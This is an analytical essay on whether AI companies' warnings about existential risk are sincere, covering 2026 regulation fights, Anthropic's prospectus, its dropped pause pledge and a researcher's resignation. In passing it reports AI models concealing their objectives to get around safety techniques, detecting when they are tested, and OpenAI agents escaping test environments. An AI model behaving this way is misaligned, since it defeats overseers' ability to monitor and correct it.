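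The dispute revived in the summer of 2026. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In August Sacks said that Amodei was also behind the idea. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where American drivers wait in line for licences, and said the self-regulation was cover for a new government agency. He argued that waiting for approval would slow every developer, that China would win, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

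The last two predictions conflict slightly. An agency that severely slowed Anthropic and Google would benefit them little unless it slowed their competitors more, which would depend on how testing works and who has to submit to it.

### How a testing rule could protect large firms

Suppose a law requires every new model to pass an examination before release. A large company's first advantage is that much of the cost is fixed. To test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, a developer has to pay for biologists, outside evaluators and secure laboratories, which cost roughly the same for a rich developer as for a poor one. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If compliance cost $20 million a year, an invented figure, Anthropic would spend about 0.1 percent of its revenue from that quarter alone, while a startup with annual sales of $40 million would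 spend half of them.

Delays in approval add to the burden. A large company can sell last year's model while it waits for approval of a new one, but a startup with only one model earns nothing until that model is approved. Investors may therefore refuse to fund a company that can't sell its product until an examiner approves it.

Large companies may also help write the examination. Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would pay for the standards body, though its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. A committee drawing on the best available expertise will tend to adopt the methods the leading laboratories already use. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected on CNBC that a small group of companies should not set the rules for everyone, according to Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA*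 (2026). According to the same report, the companies would need a law to set up the body, partly to protect them from accusations of running a cartel.

Open-weight models could also be harder to approve. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot monitor how people use the model, block dangerous requests or withdraw it if something goes wrong, as it could if it kept the model on its own servers. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An examiner worried about misuse would therefore have to assess what the model could do without any safeguards, and could fail it while passing an equally capable model whose weights are not published. Startups could then lose the free models they build on, as opponents of SB 1047 had feared.

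Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, replies that licensing does not necessarily lead to regulatory capture and that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That is correct, but it doesn't show which kind of licensing Anthropic wants. The size thresholds Anthropic has backed are better evidence of that.

| Date | Measure | Anthropic's part | Developers covered |
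|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Federal transparency standard | Proposed it | About $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Endorsed it | For the main duties, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million |
| June 2026 | Advanced AI Framework, with compulsory testing | Proposed it | A model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending |

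The first row comes from Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI*. The company gave the amounts as examples from internal discussion and invited startups to comment. The last row comes from the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. Quartz (2026) reported its thresholds. The framework would let a government agency block or delay models that posed a catastrophic risk from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or AI systems that speed up AI development.

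These numbers are evidence against Sacks's claim. The startup with $40 million in sales would be exempt from all three measures unless it spent about $1 billion a year. Between 2025 and 2026, Anthropic raised its suggested revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million while proposing much heavier duties. A company trying to burden newcomers would have lowered the revenue threshold. Anthropic's proposed computing threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, but a developer would also have to meet one of the financial conditions to be covered.

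A narrower version of Sacks's argument still holds. Developing a competitive frontier model now costs billions, so a startup that could threaten Anthropic would pass the spending threshold before it had much revenue. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a startup meeting a $500 million revenue threshold, but WIRED thought a few promising ones might. For a challenger already spending $1 billion, the hypothetical $20 million would be a minor burden, but a delay of several months could be serious. The thresholds also don't protect a small firm that relies on free models from a company large enough to be covered. And a legislature that has created an examiner can lower the thresholds later.

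The exemption also makes the proposed rules a poorer match for the danger, because a model that could kill everyone could do so whether or not its developer earned $500 million. Newsom made a similar complaint when he vetoed SB 1047. Anthropic reasons that only very large developers can currently train such models. If that changes, its exemptions will leave a gap in the protection that benefits the small firms Sacks wants to defend.

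### The draft bill of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill. The bill would require large developers to test their models, publish the findings and submit to outside evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model.

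The draft would also override some state laws, including parts of California's. In June Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Critics doubted that the draft was strong enough to justify overriding state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House that summer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought it showed that Anthropic was more afraid of a government that might enforce rules against it than of one that couldn't enforce rules at all.

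Sacks says Anthropic asks for too much regulation in order to hurt competitors. Mowshowitz, who thinks AI could well kill everyone and wants strict regulation, says it asked for too little in order to protect itself. The text of the draft supports Mowshowitz better, because it weakens enforcement against every covered company and puts no extra burden on newcomers. Sacks had a point when he complained at the end of November about the gap between Amodei's "high-minded words" and the deeds of his lobbyists, but this draft called for lighter regulation.

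Bullock offered a more charitable explanation. Someone who takes the danger seriously might still limit the government's emergency powers if they expected the president to abuse them against a company he disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and in June Commerce Department export restrictions led the company to switch off its best models for all customers for nearly three weeks. These events also gave it a commercial reason to want such powers limited, so we can't tell from the draft which reason weighed more.

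Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered the critics in a public statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the draft translated the published framework for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company would like to see in law. He said its risk thresholds came directly from California's law, and that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse. He promised to make it clearer that the states would keep an important role. He also compared the proposed court procedure with the handling of urgent chemical and workplace hazards. Mowshowitz objected that those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He argued that the government should therefore be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards.

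A company that talks about existential risk cannot easily answer that objection. A judge can act quickly on a leaking tank because someone can see the leak. But if a model can hide what it is doing, nobody may be able to prove an "imminent" danger until it is too late. On this point Anthropic asked for less than its own warning implies, as Sunak had in 2023. By 30 November Amodei was asking for more. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that he proposed that developers assess the risks before training an advanced model, and suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to build its successor.

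### The prospectus

Ten days after the draft bill leaked, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. According to an Associated Press report carried by Mint, 93 of its 335 pages (about 28%) cover "risk factors", the things that could hurt investors. In SpaceX's earlier prospectus, risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages (roughly 15%).

ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes in full the one sentence that warns about humanity. In that sentence, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic gave no probability there and did not say whether it shared the concerns.

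American securities law gives such a document more weight than a speech. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue if the prospectus contains a materially false statement or leaves out a material fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, the executives who sign and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show they checked the contents with reasonable care. The prospectus also has a different audience, since Amodei may want to alarm senators and the public but wants investors to buy. The State of AI, a news site, argues that existential risk had been "unusually cheap" for Anthropic to discuss until then, since naming the danger was part of its brand.

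The same law also encourages companies to warn about as many dangers as they can. Investors can sue over a danger the company hid, but they can rarely sue over one it disclosed that never happened. If the danger does happen, the company can use the warning in its defence. Congress protected established public companies' forecasts when they come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded first share offerings, so a company going public has to rely on a similar rule developed by judges. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists of risks are common.

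Anthropic probably had to disclose this risk. Its chief executive had spent years talking about catastrophe, and leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have given shareholders grounds to sue. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) was already trying out wordings for the passage in September. Anthropic's speeches more or less forced the disclosure, whether or not anyone believed them, so we should not count the speeches and the disclosure as independent evidence.

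The sentence is only weak evidence of belief. In the earlier invented example, the probability of disbelief was 22.2%. Suppose that lawyers for a disbelieving company would include the sentence 95% of the time, and lawyers for a believing company 99% of the time. Reading it would then lower the probability of disbelief to 21.5%.

Some of the less quotable passages are better evidence because they are claims about the present that a court could check. Anthropic stated that its most capable models had already shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also said its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It expected that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended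 might decline as a result. Even the long sentence contains one checkable fact, that people within the company had raised the concern. If these statements were false, Anthropic would have put its directors at legal risk to make its product look worse. The statements don't show that AI could kill everyone, but they make it hard to argue that the company invented its worries for politicians.

The prospectus can also be read as supporting a charge of exaggeration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and concludes that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over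 the whole internet. He therefore gave the public an alarming estimate within a few weeks of giving investors only a vague sentence about the risk.

The two statements differ greatly in tone but do not quite conflict, since "could pose existential risks" is true of anything with a 10% chance of ending humanity. Their audiences also differ, and Anthropic had reason to reassure investors, so the milder statement may be the distorted one. An internal forecast would be much better evidence of what the company believes, if one became public.

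Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that its public positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the forms this might take, including investigations and worse treatment in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. The company said it had backed political groups and expected to continue.

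This is some evidence that Anthropic is sincere, because a company that cared only about profit might have promised to keep quiet. But the evidence is limited. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, and its costliest fight, with the Pentagon, began over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its reputation for caution also attracts business customers and employees, so Anthropic may be earning back elsewhere the money its warnings lose it in Washington.

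### The dropped pledge

The best evidence against Anthropic is that it withdrew a promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. It made the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, which said it would pause the training of more powerful models whenever those measures had not kept up with the models' abilities. The promise was the most concrete evidence any frontier developer had offered that it believed its own warnings. Anthropic's supporters could cite it when asked why a company that feared AI kept building it.

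Anthropic dropped the pledge in the third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company would now consider delaying development only if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the danger of catastrophe was serious. It promised regular risk reports and a published list of safety goals instead.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors carried on. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the world might become less safe. It had hoped in 2023 that other companies and governments would adopt similar limits, but they mostly had not.

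The explanation is coherent, and Altman had made nearly the same argument to Musk in 2015. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the voluntary promise. The promise helped its reputation for more than two years, while its models were mostly far from the worst thresholds, and Anthropic gave it up under commercial pressure as the models came closer. Amodei had already argued in 2025 that companies might lose their incentive to be open about safety as their models became more powerful, and that legislation might have to replace that incentive.

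Anthropic overstated its own restraint. That is a serious matter for anyone who trusted the company, but it is not the same as overstating the danger, and a company can withdraw such a pledge while still believing the danger is real. A company that thought the danger imaginary could have kept the pledge without giving anything up, by always judging its safeguards adequate. Anthropic chose to weaken the rule in public and take the criticism, which suggests that some people inside the company took the wording seriously.

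Critics had doubted the pledge before. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a digest of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post by a critic who saw no clear procedure by which Anthropic would decide to stop. The prospectus gives such critics more reason for doubt. In Mowshowitz's reading, the core of the business plan is to have AI systems build their successors, and Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. Yet Anthropic also lists AI-accelerated AI development among the catastrophic risks that the government should regulate. It can reconcile these positions only by saying that everyone must slow down together, so the strength of the laws it lobbies for is a fair test of its sincerity. The October draft did poorly on that test, and the November proposals did better.

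Anthropic has made some voluntary sacrifices. Amodei wrote in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. He also said the company had several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly accepts this, saying that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and at other times does not. Six weeks is a real sacrifice in an industry where the leading model changes every few months, though outsiders have only the company's word for the reason. Amodei still rejects a full pause because he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop", but since February outsiders have had no firm rule they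 could use to hold it to that.

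## The warnings of September 2026 and the charge of coordination

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, before Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Coxon had been there for about four months, and he resigned in a series of posts on X that drew more than 170 million views. Critics soon called the episode an orchestrated campaign, timed to bring in new regulation or to help Anthropic sell its shares. Coxon had no ministry or company of his own to promote, so the accusation is mostly about who was behind him.

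### Five days in September

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives the rest of his thread in Turkish. In it, he claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private. He wanted American companies to agree on the pace of development, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

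Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that more senior employees were generally more worried. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said recent progress had led him to see a meaningful risk. Researchers at OpenAI also backed the warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

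These replies support a weaker claim than Coxon's. Hubinger's estimate covers ten years, while the end of the decade was about four years away when Coxon wrote. Coxon also wrote in his thread that many people at OpenAI had not deeply taken in the danger, which is hard to reconcile with his statement about what the developers believe. Some AI workers told the BBC that they found the claims vague or laughable. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity’s end* quoted Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, as saying that the arguments "don't really hold water" and calling them "sci-fi". Coxon admitted that specific scenarios were very difficult to convey.

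So he probably exaggerated how widely his colleagues shared his fear. That makes him a less reliable witness, but it does not suggest that he doubted the danger himself, and calling his argument "vague" does not amount to calling him dishonest.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. He committed Anthropic to accepting the evaluators whatever its competitors did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to do the same, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a broad slowdown. Trump and a Pentagon official rejected the warnings, and Beijing called the American executives' concerns fearmongering.

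### Two accusations

The fullest version of the charge appears in *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (Ciel Voilé, 2026), a French website's translation of a podcast conversation. One speaker says that Coxon's account had almost no followers or earlier posts, and that three well-funded groups spread his message within 15 minutes. The speaker names Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had lobbied for SB 53, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, and Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project. He says all three groups get money from Jaan Tallinn, who also led an early investment in Anthropic. He adds that the Wall Street Journal's article about the resignation appeared a few minutes before the posts, and concludes that the newspaper must have known in advance.

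Others focus on the timing. In *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, Stauffer (2026) pointed out on 10 September that the warnings coincided with a push for new regulation. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing an opinion column for The Blaze, connected the resignation to Anthropic's share sale, which by his account had just valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion. He called the sale the culmination of a years-long campaign to amplify fears and rig the industry's rules.

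These accusations are different and hard to reconcile. If activists organised the resignation to get AI development paused, they were working against a company that was about to ask investors for money to speed it up. Tallinn would probably lose money on his stake in Anthropic if Coxon got the ban he suggested, so the stake is less suspicious than it first looks. If Anthropic organised the resignation to raise the price of its shares, it was odd to have a departing employee accuse the company of acting irresponsibly, and a senior scientist agree that it had no plan, less than seven weeks before the prospectus.

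The coincidence with new regulation is also weak evidence. By 2026 Congress or some state legislature was considering an AI bill in almost any month, so a resignation on almost any date would have coincided with one. Coxon did end up helping supporters of such bills, and within days Bernie Sanders cited him in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing. But Coxon appealed mainly to other researchers, urging them to call for different conditions at work. Other people told the public to phone their legislators, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026).

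The Associated Press gave a more plausible account of what the companies did in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). It reported that they saw the post as an opportunity to advertise their own safety work and look like cautious market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. It added that their aims might differ from Coxon's. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training its most advanced models. Companies can take advantage of a resignation without coordinating with the person who resigns. At most, doing so supports the charge that they chose what to emphasize, and Amodei's essay, which came four days after the post, fits that charge well enough.

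Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that the companies might also benefit because Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance or hacking. She pointed out that armies already use AI systems to kill people. By September, however, the hacking incidents had become part of the argument for extinction risk. Coxon cited the attack on Hugging Face in his thread, so on hacking, at least, his warning drew attention to something OpenAI would have preferred people to forget.

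### What the publicity firm did

Wilcox's best evidence is that a communications firm called DEY sought interviews for Coxon. Pirate Wires reported this on 24 September, in an investigation summarised in Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*. Pirate Wires had obtained an email in which DEY tried to book Coxon for an interview on 9 September, the day after his post. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the firm was working with him.

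DEY's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI extinction, and the firm has advised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded. It has also worked for Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, and for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.

On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all." He later told the Washington Post that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it, although he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread it. RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) fairly objects that Baier had not limited his question to the time before the post. If Pirate Wires' sources are right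 that DEY, a professional firm, was arranging Coxon's interviews that same day, his answer on television was at best misleading. Nobody has published a document showing when DEY started working with Coxon or who paid it, if anyone did. Neither Coxon nor DEY responded to Pirate Wires' requests for comment.

The dates matter because Coxon's resignation would look much more like a performance if someone had recruited him for it before he decided to quit. Help with publicity after that decision shows only that he wanted people to hear him.

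Coxon says he decided alone and then asked friends and members of the AI safety community for advice, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile carried by the Hindustan Times. He had first taken his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety job at the company. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before he left he also met Kokotajlo, who told him that quitting was the right decision. So Coxon was in touch with the movement before he resigned, and one of its leading figures encouraged him. Only the two of them can know how firm his decision already was when they met.

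The group chat may explain the first 15 minutes. RedState says Coxon presented the chat as coming after the post, but if the podcast speaker has the timing right, Coxon had probably recruited at least some of these people beforehand. The advance notice to the Wall Street Journal, if it happened, also suggests preparation. But newspapers routinely accept embargoed stories, and an employee who wants coverage can write to a reporter without an organisation's help.

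Better evidence of earlier planning concerns Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied Pirate Wires' announcement of its story to the forum Free Republic. It cites a single source with direct knowledge, who said DEY had booked interviews for Soares in advance, to overlap with Coxon's announcement. If so, DEY must have known the date. It could have learned it from Coxon or from someone he had consulted, and a firm that regularly promotes Soares would have some interviews scheduled for him anyway.

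Judging by the reports, Coxon and his friends probably prepared the publicity after he decided to resign and before he posted. The reports contain no evidence that anyone planned the resignation before he decided on it. They also do not establish what he believed, since a person who really thinks everyone might die has at least as much reason to want a publicist as someone who is pretending. Asianet Newsable notes that the Pirate Wires report does not challenge what he said about AI.

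A publicity firm could not have produced 170 million views on its own, either. Soares and Yudkowsky's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, caused far less alarm. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that people had already said versions of what Coxon said. The summer's hacking incidents are a more likely reason that so many people listened this time, although a well-prepared first hour probably helped.

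### A believer before he joined

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who dislikes the effective altruism movement's influence, makes a version of the charge. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes a "long-time AGI doomer" who went to work for the big AI companies and then timed his warning with the help of a well-organised network. But Goertzel adds that Coxon's "doomerism seems heartfelt". If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon held the belief before he had a job at an AI company or any publicity to gain, so he cannot have invented it for the occasion.

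The profile carried by the Hindustan Times partly supports this history. Coxon read *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, at school, and after university he joined a circle of London "rationalists", many of whom discuss such risks. But he was not an activist. A former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher". A friend once tried to persuade him to give up pretraining because it might be dangerous for the world, but Coxon carried on. He says he had assumed that governments would slow things down if necessary. This account fits a man whose old worry grew better than one who joined OpenAI in order to denounce it later, though it relies partly on friends who probably wish him well.

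### What each of them gave up

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before they own any of their shares. Coxon told Axios that he left after four and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation" (*Scoop*, 2026). This is the best evidence in his favour. If he had wanted money, he could have waited until November, collected the shares and then resigned just as publicly. If we start from the 22% probability of disbelief in the earlier invented example, and suppose that a disbeliever would be a quarter as likely as a believer to leave before the shares were his, the probability falls to about 7%.

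The Fortune commentary, which otherwise faults Coxon for leaving out detail, says that giving up the shares protects him from the criticism that he stands to make millions. But the criticism still partly applies, because he kept his shares in OpenAI. When a Stanford professor asked him why, Coxon answered, "I like money, bro", and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. If he were acting, he would probably have prepared a better answer. He also told the professor that he was not sure he had been right to leave and might go back, which sounds more like doubt about his choice than about the danger. He has not disclosed how many OpenAI shares he holds, but he profits if frightening people makes AI companies look more valuable and loses if it leads to a ban on better models.

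The test of cost does not account for the attention he gained, which some people would give up a good deal of money to get. He became famous overnight, and in October the speaker of the New York City Council asked him to testify at a hearing on AI.

Hubinger and Marks risked less, because they kept their jobs. Agreeing publicly that their employer had no plan was still awkward shortly before a share sale, but the risk turned out to be small once Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. They also move in much the same circles as Coxon and Christiano, so their agreement should count for less than that of people who reached the same view independently.

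Amodei gave up little on the day he published his essay. Letting evaluators in may embarrass and inconvenience a company, but it does not slow the company down unless the evaluators can stop something. The slower pace he proposed would be a sacrifice, but it depended on others joining in. Three leading companies that slow down together also give up much less than one that slows down alone, and a critic could fairly compare the arrangement to a cartel. Altman gave up about as little as Amodei by promising to match the evaluators, and Musk gave up nothing with his three words. Musk may also have liked the idea of slower rivals, as he may have in 2024 when he supported SB 1047.

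Altman reportedly delayed OpenAI's share sale as well. This counts against the idea that the two companies raised the alarm together to sell shares at a peak price, since OpenAI would then have wanted to sell while the alarm lasted. But the AP described the stock market as jittery that month, and a chief executive may postpone a sale for that reason alone. OpenAI's pause in training probably cost it more than the delay. But the pause followed incidents in which the company's agents got out of their test environments, so OpenAI had reason to stop whether or not anyone there feared extinction.

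### Whether doom sells

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks that Coxon's warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he argues that companies worth a trillion dollars need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. He calls the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not".

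The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He says the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. His own history of the idea weakens this claim, because he traces the warnings to a 2014 book by Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, and to the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling chatbots. Ball also says that the tech companies now seem to believe the myth, so he is no longer accusing them of making it up. He is more convincing when he complains about deference. He thinks journalists treated Coxon and Hubinger as authorities on the end of the world because they build AI models, and knowing how to train a model isn't enough to know how likely it is to kill people.

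Serazio allows that the advertising may be unintended, so his argument is not evidence of motive. A sincere warning would make the product look just as powerful as a cynical one. Anyone using the argument to question a speaker's honesty would have to point to something that would not be expected from a sincere speaker.

If the warnings were a sales tactic, one might expect executives, for instance, to sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon says they sound more frightened in private. Marks says more senior people tend to be more worried, which is also evidence against a tactic, since one would expect senior people to be more cynical about a sales pitch. Both men are describing their own colleagues, and outsiders can't check their accounts without internal messages.

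If warnings of extinction were a sales pitch, one would also expect every company selling powerful AI to use them. Meta and Nvidia benefit as much as Anthropic from the belief that AI is powerful, yet Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. This evidence fits only a narrower version of the theory, in which fear helps Anthropic because of its particular reputation for caution.

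The content of the warning also seems ill suited to advertising. Boasting about a model's power helps sales, but admitting that nobody can supervise it should deter customers who want it for routine work such as answering emails. Coxon told Axios that models detect when they are being tested and reason about it, which makes them sound clever but hard to trust. Guerrero-Saade suspects that the frightening scenarios help companies recruit a certain kind of employee. That may be true, but Coxon was urging such employees to ask whether they should start the next training run at all.

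Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes including entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold AI to the public, some company would presumably have paid to broadcast it. The warnings could instead be aimed at investors, in which case they should intensify before a share sale and fade afterwards. The September warnings fit the first half of that prediction, but they would also fit a response to alarming accidents over the summer. Anthropic's statements about extinction in the year after its share sale will be a better test.

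## The Trump administration: from "hoax" to a signed accord

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, ABC News, 2026). Fifteen days later he signed an accord with six technology companies, which promised to watch for models that break into computer systems or help people make weapons. His administration has therefore accused others of inventing dangers, but has also cited dangers when it wanted something from AI companies.

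### Whom Trump blamed

Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and put it in the same category as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments. He also attacked the AI executives who had asked for restraint. TechRadar's *'Whoever wins AI, wins!' Trump warns 'traitors and leakers' to 'beware'* reproduces a long post in which he alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, but did not say who had conspired with whom. In the same post, he wrote that Amodei was pretending to be a "perfect little angel", claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and told traitors and leakers to beware.

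According to Basu, David Sacks, who had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. Donors did pay for a network of advisers in Washington, and Coxon's friends did help spread his announcement. But a psyop is a deception, and neither fact shows that the people involved doubted the danger.

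Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and technology, had dismissed Coxon's warning four days before Trump's posts. Constantin reported that he called it a doom loop. 杨 reported in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that Michael attributed the worry to fear of data centres and of change. Michael thought markets, cooperation within the industry and contact with the government could limit any harm. His charge was milder than Trump's because he was calling people frightened, not dishonest.

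Some Republicans took the warning seriously. Ted Cruz, who had accused Biden's officials of wanting to censor speech, said on the television programme The View that Coxon's thread was concerning and that AI posed "a catastrophic risk".

### Would an industry ask for its own ruin?

Trump asked when the heads of any industry had ever wanted rules that, with strong enforcement, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a criticism of their business sense, but it is also, probably unintentionally, an objection to the theory that executives warn of extinction to win helpful rules. If the rules would ruin the companies, the companies can't be asking for them to get rich.

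Vice President JD Vance suggested nearly the opposite on the same day. He found it weird that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to an AP report carried by Business Standard. The phrase implies that the companies would secretly benefit from regulation. A rule could ruin one company and help another, but it couldn't do both to the same company.

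An industry leader has wanted regulation before. In 2009 Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported a law that gave the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco. Competitors nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because limits on advertising would make it harder to win smokers away from the leading brand. But Philip Morris expected to survive the law. An industry that sought its own ruin would contradict the theory of regulatory capture.

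Trump's objection therefore depends on how severe the executives' demands were. Outside evaluators would not bankrupt Anthropic, nor would the draft bill it later showed to Congress. Amodei's call for a slower pace is better evidence for Trump's point. A company about to sell shares on the promise of rapid growth had little commercial reason to ask for slower growth, unless it expected its competitors to slow down more. A company could also have an innocent reason to want a costly rule, since the rule would bind everyone at once. Altman wrote that weekend that pacing would be worth the cost, and that the companies would need the government's help with international coordination.

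### The accord

Six executives signed the accord on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon also came to the White House but did not sign.

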